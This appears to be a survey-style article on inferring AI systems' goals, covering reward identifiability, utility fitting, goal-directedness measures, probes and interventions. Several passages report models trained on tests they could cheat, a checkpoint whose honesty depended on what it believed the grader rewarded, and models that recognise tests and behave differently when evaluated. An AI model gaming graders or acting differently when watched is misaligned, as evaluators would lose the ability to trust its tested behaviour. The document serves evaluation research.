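| gpt-oss-120b trained on tests it could cheat | Coding style | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Coding style | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5 trained on tests it could cheat | Coding style | 15 points |

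Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the two cheating models separately, so they were an independent check on the method.

Suppose an AI model initially leans towards a behaviour with log-odds b, the grader's approval adds g, and the other authority's disapproval subtracts d. The log-odds are b + g − d in the first copy and b − g + d in the second, so the gap is 2(g − d). The initial leaning b cancels out, as intended, but adding the same amount to g and d also leaves the gap unchanged. A model influenced by neither authority and one influenced strongly and equally by both would each have a gap of zero, though they would act differently if only one authority had a preference.

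This ambiguity is continuous and substantive. Adding more authorities doesn't remove it, because each comparison gives only a difference. An evaluator could set the influence of EU law to zero, but that would assume the model doesn't care about the law.

There is also a discrete ambiguity, since a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid being retrained and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish these motives, because both make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader as long as the grader has some power over the model. The two motives could lead to different behaviour when the grader has no such power.

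A zero gap is also hard to interpret because the documents sometimes failed to influence the model during a task, even though it could recall their content when asked. The researchers had to revise them many times to get reliable results. The growth in the gap during training is more convincing than its size at any one checkpoint, since a bias in the documents would affect every checkpoint. However, the evidence for this growth comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

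### When the model may recognise the test

Another reason Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in a prompt was that models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and chose what they thought the testers were looking for. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes an extreme case. One AI does what its designers intend, while another has a different goal but knows that its designers will penalise it for showing that goal. Both behave the same way in training.

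Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about such cases under three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes the AI in only a finite set of the possible interactions.
2. The AI's behaviour may depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested, such as the format of a prompt.
3. At least two hypotheses about the AI imply the same behaviour in the observed interactions and different behaviour elsewhere.

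Under these assumptions, no test limited to the observed interactions can distinguish the two hypotheses. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a record as the product of the probabilities of each question and answer in it, averaged over the signal. If every answer has the same probability under both hypotheses, so does every record. The test therefore identifies only a class of policies that agree on the observed interactions.

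The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem shows less than it might seem to. The proof also doesn't require the AI to respond to the signal, and the CoinRun agents satisfied the third assumption without recognising any test. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, and it doesn't establish that a particular model belongs to a misleading pair, or how likely that is. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to switch its response when a prompt announced an evaluation. The model did this perfectly on new questions, but it gave the intended response only 15.9% of the time when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. Such policies therefore exist, but this isn't evidence that ordinary training produces them.

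The evaluator's next step depends on whether the AI can recognise tests. In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to distinguish the two goals. If an AI can recognise every test, adding more tests will only show how it behaves when tested.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated robots on a grid with lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout, but only half the time in deployment. One robot always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the cautious robot failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%. In deployment, the cautious robot failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48.381%.

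There is a limit to how far behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Suppose the two are equally likely, and let I be the mutual information between the signal and which of them the AI is in, measured with natural logarithms. The AI can find out where it is only through the signal, so the probability of any action can't differ between the two by more than

√(2I)

If the AI's only cue is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points. If the cue is right 90% of the time, I is about 0.37 and the limit is 86 points. For the lava world, I is about 0.22 and the limit is 66 points, while the actual difference is about 48 points.

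So making tests harder to recognise helps, even if evaluators can't make them perfect. But the signal has to include everything the AI sees. If real use offers an opportunity to cause serious harm that no test can imitate, the AI can tell from the opportunity itself that it isn't being tested. It is also hard to show that I is small, because the AI might be able to tell tests from real use even if a classifier can't. And a limit of 10 points isn't very reassuring if taking the action even once would be a disaster.

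### Recovering a reward from a model's text

Some researchers try to infer a language model's reward from what it writes. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, took two small models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and trained them with a known reward to write less toxic text. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the originals, and looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic one higher. The reward had the form

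R(o) = w·h(o) + b

where h(o) is the list of numbers by which the original model represents the output o, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with an accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

The constant b and the scale of w don't affect the ranking of responses to a single prompt. The constant does matter when a fixed cutoff is used to decide which outputs are toxic, because changing b moves outputs across the cutoff. It also matters when comparing responses to different prompts, because each prompt has its own constant, which the model's behaviour doesn't determine.

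The direction of w affects which outputs the reward favours. If the non-toxic outputs are also blander, the recovered reward could favour low toxicity, blandness or any mixture of the two. These rewards would score a vivid but harmless joke differently. High accuracy on text where toxicity and vividness go together doesn't show which reward is right. The choice of pairs also built toxicity into the data, so recovering a reward that detects it isn't strong evidence that the model learned to avoid only toxicity. Joselowitz and colleagues acknowledge that more than one reward can fit.

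Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce this ambiguity by concentrating on difficult pairs of outputs, which the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Let w be the reward's weights and d the better output's representation minus the worse one's. They require w·d ≥ 0 for ordinary pairs and w·d ≥ M for difficult pairs, where M is a positive margin. They prove that the extra requirements always shrink the set of acceptable weights, and conclude that the recovered reward is less ambiguous.

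However, most of the weights that the theorem guarantees to remove differ only in scale from weights that remain. Suppose w = (1, 0.1), d = (0, 1) and M = 1. Then w·d is 0.1, so w is excluded, but (10, 1) is allowed even though it ranks every output the same way. Because the difficult pairs were already in the data, the new requirements rule out only rankings with an exact tie on a difficult pair. Researchers can rule out more by also limiting the size of w, but they are then assuming that the two outputs differ by at least a certain amount, which the model's choices haven't shown.

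The experiments are better evidence for the method. Patel and colleagues knew the true reward and found that their method recovered rewards closer to it than standard methods did, including on STARC, a measure that ignores differences in scale and potential shaping. When they trained models on the recovered rewards, toxicity fell nearly as much as with the true reward. These results show that concentrating on difficult pairs can help in practice, though an evaluator studying an unfamiliar model has no true reward to compare with.

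### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Another approach is to ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made them choose one. They assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

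Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

The zero point of these utilities is arbitrary, and so is the unit, as long as μ and σ are rescaled together. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that the zero point and unit are also arbitrary for utilities based on choices between gambles. The spacing between outcomes is only as reliable as the assumption that their utilities follow bell curves.

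The most widely discussed results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Like the courier robot's trade-off between pay and distance, this exchange rate doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of the utility scale, but it can depend on the number of lives. The researchers fitted a curve, a ln N + b, to the utility of N units of each good. If the curve is ln N for good X and 0.5 ln N + 1 for good Y, one unit of Y is worth about 2.7 units of X, but 100 units of Y are worth only about 27, so a single exchange rate would be misleading.

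The labels on the options should also be arbitrary, but a model might favour whatever is called "A". Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, and for two models they found similar utilities across different labels, wordings and languages. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests for label bias more directly by giving the same option both labels, in which case the model should choose each label half the time.

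A single utility function may still be the wrong description of a model's preferences. Like the two-goal agent, the model might switch between rankings from one conversation to the next instead of applying one ranking noisily. A mixture of rankings can produce results that no single utility function could. If a model is equally likely to use the rankings x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, each two thirds of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) collected forced choices between every pair of items in four datasets, controlling for order, wording and labels, and found that several rankings predicted these choices better than one.

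If a model must choose between two options and picks each half the time, the results may not show whether it is indifferent or its answer depends on details that the question leaves out. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas. It excluded those answers from the rankings but reported how often models gave them.

The most important test of the utilities is whether they predict anything other than answers to questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, but these questions still ask for a preference.

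In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged the best. Other language models compared the pieces without knowing what had been promised.

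| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case the first result would reflect their beliefs more than their values. The effect of harmful outcomes is evidence against this, though it might be a trained reaction to harmful requests that doesn't depend on believing them. Either way, a utility function that guides a model's work can fit the same choices as one that only summarises its answers, and changing the scale or labels can't show which one the model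 has.

### What an evaluation report should state

A report on the coin-and-exit test might say:

> We considered agents that value the coin at w and the exit at 1 − w, plan competently and discount by 0.9 per step. When one target was five steps closer than the other, the agent we tested always chose the closer one. Any w from 0.371 to 0.629 fits this. All agents in this range will choose a target that is at least five steps closer, but we can't predict what ours will do when the distances are equal. We didn't test whether it responds to the coin's colour or its shape.

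The report should separate this range from sampling error, which more trials would reduce. It should also identify the numbers that depend on a convention, so that nobody compares the sizes of utilities fitted to two models as if they had a common unit.

A report of no effect needs evidence that the test could have detected one. Højmark and colleagues provided this evidence by testing models with known loyalties, and Zhou and Ackerman provided it by instructing models to make an effort. A positive result needs a baseline, such as how often an agent would hit a coin if it were invisible.

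For language models, the report should also describe how the tests differ from real use and how the evaluators checked whether the model noticed. It should make only predictions that hold for every remaining candidate goal. For the late o3 checkpoint, evaluators could report that on these tasks its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. That holds whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The report should leave open what the model would do with no grader to please, because that depends on which of these is true.

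## Detecting goal-directedness when the goal is not known

Nobody could tell from the CoinRun agents' behaviour in training whether their goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level, but their steady progress past enemies and obstacles still looks like evidence that they had a goal. An evaluator might therefore be able to show that a system pursues a goal without identifying it.

A measure of goal-directedness can be identified even if the goal can't be, as long as the measure has the same value for every goal in the equivalence class. Finding a good measure is difficult. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, but that researchers still lack definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure either.

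### A score based on prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

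Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which. The observer first draws a causal model with three variables: the side the cheese is on (S), the direction the mouse goes (D) and whether it gets the cheese (T). S affects D and T, and D affects T. The observer then treats D as a decision and proposes a utility that depends on T, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

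Next, the observer works out how a mouse with this utility would behave at each level of success. To average 0.6, it has to get the cheese 80% of the time, but it could do this in many ways, such as going towards the cheese 95% of the time when it is on the left and 65% when it is on the right. MEG uses the most random policy that achieves the average, which is to go towards the cheese 80% of the time on both sides. Choosing any other policy would mean assuming something about the mouse that doesn't follow from the utility. Across all levels of success, these are the policies an agent with an entropy bonus would follow at different values of β, including negative ones.

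Finally, the observer finds the β whose policy best predicts the real mouse. The score is

average of log(probability the policy gives to the mouse's choice) − log(1/2)

where 1/2 is the probability that a random guess gives to each choice. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, this is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 + log 2 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | Score |
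|---|---|---|
| 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if we add a constant to the utility or multiply it by any nonzero number, including a negative one. Reversing the utility therefore doesn't change the score. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that reliably finds it, because neither is likely to behave that way by accident. MacDermott and colleagues also describe a variant that makes the score negative if the mouse does worse than chance.

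The original version suits an observer who only wants to know whether there is a goal. The customer who always orders tea may be good at getting tea or very bad at getting coffee, and both explanations give the same score. Potential shaping doesn't affect the score either if the adjustments cancel by the end of the episode, because the shaped and unshaped rewards then lead to the same policy at every β.

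Scores from different tasks aren't comparable because they add up over decisions. A mouse that makes twenty separate choices of this kind and gets 80% of them right scores 3.9, while a perfect mouse with one choice scores 0.69.

### Searching for a goal that fits

If the observer doesn't know which utility to propose, MEG uses the highest score of any utility in a chosen class. Suppose the class contains every utility that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. If we ignore differences in units and zero points, there are three: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring. The score for the 80% mouse is still 0.19.

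Enlarging the class of utilities can never lower the score and often raises it. If the utility can also depend on which side the cheese is on, the score of the mouse that succeeds 95% of the time on the left and 65% on the right rises from 0.19 to 0.27, because cheese on the left can now be worth more to it. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for every utility that depends only on whether it gets the cheese. But if the class includes utilities based on where the mouse ends up, this mouse scores the maximum, 0.69, even if it goes left only because of an injured leg.

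MacDermott and colleagues saw a similar effect in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal near a cliff while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They trained optimal agents with goal regions of different lengths, then calculated the score both by using the true reward and by searching over utilities.

| Length of goal region (squares) | Score for the true reward | Score found by searching |
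|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a long goal region, many policies succeed, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. But the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path much better than the true reward does. The search therefore finds strong evidence of a goal but identifies the wrong one. In the first row, it found a lower score than the true reward gives, probably because it got stuck before reaching the best utility. The utilities were neural networks, for which this kind of search guarantees only a lower bound on the best score.

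An observer can detect goal-directedness without guessing the agent's ultimate goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, a courier that can affect its pay only through its deliveries will score at least as high for deliveries as for pay. This makes goal-directedness easier to detect, but makes it harder to tell whether an outcome is the agent's goal or a means to something else.

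The searched score depends only on the policy, the environment and the class of utilities. Observationally equivalent goals produce the same policy and therefore the same score, so the score is identified. But this doesn't identify whether the agent has a goal, because, as Amin and Singh pointed out, an indifferent agent can behave exactly like one with a goal. An indifferent agent that happened to go towards the cheese every time would score 0.69. Under MEG, this behaviour counts as evidence of a goal only on the assumption that an agent without one would choose at random.

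### Any behaviour maximises something

The mouse that always goes left is a mild case of a more general problem, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that equals 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same kind of reward for an agent that never makes mistakes. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises an argument that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah based on this construction, that maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed.

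The argument is valid, but it rules out only tests of whether some utility function fits the behaviour. A test can still measure how well a utility function fits and how simple it is, or check whether it continues to fit when circumstances change.

One reply is to restrict MEG to utilities that depend only on the effects of the agent's actions, not on the actions themselves. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's MEG with respect to the text it writes wouldn't tell us much, because the text is its action. The observer still has to choose which effects to include, and in a very small world even a utility based on effects can be trivial. Excluding the mouse's decision D doesn't help, for example, because the mouse's final position reveals which way it went.

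Another reply is to count how many goals a policy serves. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) take the ratio of the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward and solving for a near-optimal policy to the probability of drawing that policy directly. The two-state world has four deterministic policies, so a direct draw gives each a probability of 1/4. If we draw a random reward for being in each state, B is better half the time, and the optimal policy is then to go to B and stay there. Otherwise, it is to go to A and stay there. These two policies therefore get a ratio of 2. Always staying put and always switching get a ratio of 0, because they are optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal. But if the rewards attach to actions instead, always staying put can be the best policy for many rewards, so the ratio again depends on the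 class of rewards.

### Agents and devices

Simplicity offers a third way to exclude trivial goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. The paper gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half, calculates how well it predicts the behaviour, and uses Bayes' rule to get the probability that the system is an agent.

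Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas describing the stone as wanting to reach the ground leaves its path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because the goal "keep the room near this temperature" and the mechanism "start heating if it is too cold" are about equally simple. For the neural network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is much shorter than a full description of the mechanism, which would be a huge list of numbers.

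Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wants to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The possible devices respond only to their last move and whatever is in front of them. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Verdict |
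|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1, or 30.3 if goals can change | Depends on the class |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92% probability) |

The fourth row shows how much the class matters. The device explanation is better by a factor of about a trillion if an agent must keep one goal throughout, but the agent explanation is better by an even larger factor if the agent can change its goal. Both explanations of the random mover are poor, and it counts as a device only because the device explanation is slightly better.

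Whether the observer infers an agent or a device also depends on how they measure simplicity. If only the length of a description matters, the devices include one with a built-in general-purpose planner, which can imitate any agent. The evidence for an agent can then never exceed a limit set by the length of that planner's description. Penalising slow programs as well reduces this problem, but it can make everything look like an agent, because the agent explanation isn't penalised for its planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by doubling the penalty for complicated goals. They don't derive the correction from a more basic principle, and they describe the resulting probability as subjective.

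### Changing what the goal requires

The oldest test comes from animal psychology. It relies on the fact that a goal combines with new information about the world to produce new behaviour. Once a rat has learned to run to water at one place in a maze, the experimenter moves the water. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that if the rat stops going to the old place with minimal further training, researchers take this as evidence of a goal, whereas a rat with a habit would keep going there.

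We can't use the trivial utility to predict the result of such a test, because "do whatever it does" fits both a rat that changes course and one that doesn't. We can always write another trivial utility that fits the result afterwards, so the evaluator has to choose a candidate utility before the test, using some preference for simple or natural ones.

A system that fails the test for one goal may still be pursuing another. The CoinRun agents ignored the moved coin, which an evaluator might have mistaken for habit, but they navigated new levels skilfully to get to the end.

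MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures prediction only in the situations where the observer applies it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest extending the measure to cover deliberate changes in the environment, which might distinguish true goals from ones that happened to fit.

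### Whether there is a fact to detect

Each reply to the triviality argument relies on a choice by the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency exists only relative to a *reference frame*. This frame is a set of commitments about where the system ends and its environment begins, what counts as causing an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and an observer can dismiss this goal as meaningless only by first committing to a view of which goals are meaningful.

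Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because they also suggest that we could select a frame by how well it predicts and explains behaviour. A frame in which the broken thermostat is trying to control the temperature is poor by that standard, since it predicts no better than "the output never changes".

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues more directly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its objections to MEG are about special cases. If there is no cheese in the corridor, a mouse looking for cheese may wander in the same way as one that isn't. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, we again can't infer its goal from its choices. MEG is 0 whenever the mouse can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the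 highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. This is correct, but it is a reason to test the mouse where there is cheese. MacDermott and colleagues also say that a low score is only a lack of evidence.

Their objection about granularity is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or just to stop being hungry, and we can always add another detail to the description of a goal and ask whether the mouse cares about it. This is a severe problem for an observer who wants to know which goal the mouse has. It is less of a problem for the claim that the mouse has some goal, because a mouse that finds cheese reliably will score well on most of these descriptions.

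Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Calculating the best strategies quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. An evaluator could hold one mouse's behaviour fixed and measure the other's response, but the result would apply only against that opponent.

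Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell, from a language model's internal activity, whether its fine-tuning had used feedback on one word per passage or on every word. They treated the sparser feedback as a stand-in for more goal-directed training. The classifier still worked on models trained with a different dataset, but being trained on sparse feedback is very different from having a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that different systems can pursue the same goal with completely different mechanisms. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, since a mouse searching for cheese may represent only "something yellow".

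To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers did no better than chance at telling from the weights which task a network had learned. This shows that goals can be hard to read from raw weights, but not that they are hard to read from activity, which Xu and Rivera used. The experiment also tested whether a classifier could tell the two tasks apart, which is a different question from whether a network has a goal.

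Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observing features such as persistence, without trying to define the goal. They accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers make the assumptions clear, and that simulations may become outdated as people use AI in new ways.

### Behaviour or inner structure

These disagreements stem from a dispute about what goal-directedness is. One view is that it is a pattern in a system's behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems are just mechanisms and that talk of their goals is a useful fiction. It replies that, by Dennett's criterion, needing to attribute goals to a system to explain its behaviour is at least good evidence that the system really has them. We attribute goals to people and animals on similar grounds, without knowing how their brains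 store them.

*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, an essay by Adam Shimi, argues that even a definition of goal-directedness based on structure has to pick out systems that behave in certain ways, because people worry about goal-directed AI for what it might do, such as resisting correction. On this view, two systems that would do the same thing in every possible situation are equally dangerous, even if they work differently inside.

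On the other view, goal-directedness depends on what is inside the system, and the pattern in its behaviour is only evidence of it. A rat that goes to water out of habit and a rat that has water as its goal can behave identically until someone moves the water, but they already differ before then. A commenter on Shimi's essay points out that a goal-directed system could temporarily imitate almost any behaviour in order to deceive. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to. If such a mechanism exists, an evaluator who located it might learn which outcomes the system would pursue, including in untested situations. MacDermott and colleagues give this as a possible advantage of studying internals over their own method.

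The two sides would disagree about systems with the same complete policy but different mechanisms. Evaluators never see a complete policy, though, so even someone who thinks goal-directedness is entirely about behaviour has a reason to examine a system's mechanism, because it is evidence about what the system would do in situations they haven't observed. Shimi also makes this point, and says that structural knowledge is probably necessary in practice.

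### Separating effort from ability

A low score can also mean that a system is pursuing a goal badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower, but it can measure the blocks only with a noisy ruler. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block. They then simulate the tower it would build if it estimated every block that accurately. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own towers 16 cm, the model scores 0.5. A model that estimates heights poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as the simulated ones.

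Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, often because the models took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. Combining several skills in a longer task could itself be an ability that the separate tests don't measure, so the shortfall may not be due to a lack of effort. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that worked hard at something else would score low.

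### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to ability by asking whether a model's mistakes make sense given what it seems to believe. They gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. They let the model see the whole map because, in trials with hidden squares, both it and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, kept backtracking and entering known dead ends. This would have made it hard to tell poor ability from lack of a goal.

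The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. It made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on those with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to superficial features of the map.

Arghal and colleagues also added objects that might distract the model. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. They suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. An evaluator could also describe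 it as having a second, weaker goal, and these results don't distinguish the two explanations.

To find out how the model represented the map, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate network for recovering information from a model's internal activity. The probe classified each square as agent, goal, wall or open space. It was right about 70% of the time, and up to 76% on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe reached 39%. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions, but it was much less reliable about walls.

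The researchers then calculated the best moves on both the real map and the map recovered by the probe:

| Grids | Moves optimal on the real map | Moves optimal on the recovered map | Mistakes that were optimal on the recovered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average over all five sizes | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |
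| Maze-like grids of all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The last column is meant to separate ability from goal pursuit. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map would have been right on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The other columns make this less convincing. If the model acts on the map that the probe recovers, that map should predict its moves better than the real one does, but on average it predicts them slightly worse. Depending on the grid size, 61% to 87% of the moves that looked like mistakes on the recovered map were right on the real one, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the probe's errors. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the match, but it also makes more moves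 count as optimal.

Another probe was trained to recover the model's next ten moves all at once from its activity. The probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model's written reasoning, and 66.5% using activity from after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activity from before the reasoning was more informative, but the probe recovered the first five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model's activity therefore contains some information about its plans, mostly for the next few steps.

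A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers also replaced the model's activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, and checked whether the model's move changed to match. When they replaced the activity in one layer of the network, the move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. When they replaced it in every layer at once, the move always changed. The second result shows that the model's choice depends on its internal activity, but not which part of that activity represents the goal.

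## Reading objectives from a model's internals

Someone who has a model's weights can record its internal activity, overwrite part of that activity and see what the model does next, as the researchers did with the language model in the maze. Such interventions produce observations that no record of behaviour contains.

### What an intervention can show

Suppose two small networks both compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. Network 1 outputs 1 if its "a or b" unit is on and its "a and b" unit is off. Network 2 outputs 1 if either of its hidden units is on.

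| Inputs | Network 1: "a or b" | Network 1: "a and b" | Network 2: "a, not b" | Network 2: "b, not a" | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. But suppose we give both networks the inputs 1 and 1, then overwrite each hidden unit in turn with the value it has for 0 and 0. In network 1, switching off "a and b" changes the output from 0 to 1. In network 2, both hidden units are already off, so nothing changes.

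A similar method might work on the CoinRun agents. If a researcher knew where an agent stored the coin's position, they could overwrite it and see whether the agent changed course. Moving the coin is easier, but if a model can recognise tests, an internal edit may be the only way to make it treat a situation as real.

### Different weights, same function

A model's internals have their own ambiguities. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys ways to change a network's weights without changing its output for any input.

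If we swap two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order, so the output doesn't change. In a network that uses the tanh function, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron also leaves the output unchanged. Both ambiguities are discrete, and together they give a layer of ten tanh neurons 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent descriptions.

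Many networks instead use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which allows a continuous ambiguity. We can multiply the weights into a neuron by any positive number if we divide the weights out of it by the same number:

3 × max(0, 2x) = 1.5 × max(0, 4x)

Language models have a much larger continuous family. Their *attention heads* decide which earlier words to use by multiplying a query vector q by a key vector k. For any invertible matrix g,

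(q g⁻¹)(k gᵀ)ᵀ = q g⁻¹ g kᵀ = q kᵀ

so we can rotate or stretch the coordinates of the queries if we adjust the keys to match. If these vectors have 64 dimensions, each head has 64² = 4,096 free numbers of this kind, and a claim about "the third coordinate of the query" says nothing about what the model computes.

All these ambiguities are matters of convention for predicting what the network will do, but they can still cause trouble when describing an intervention. For example, rescaling neuron 5 changes the effect of "set neuron 5 to 1", but not of "give neuron 5 the value it has on this other input".

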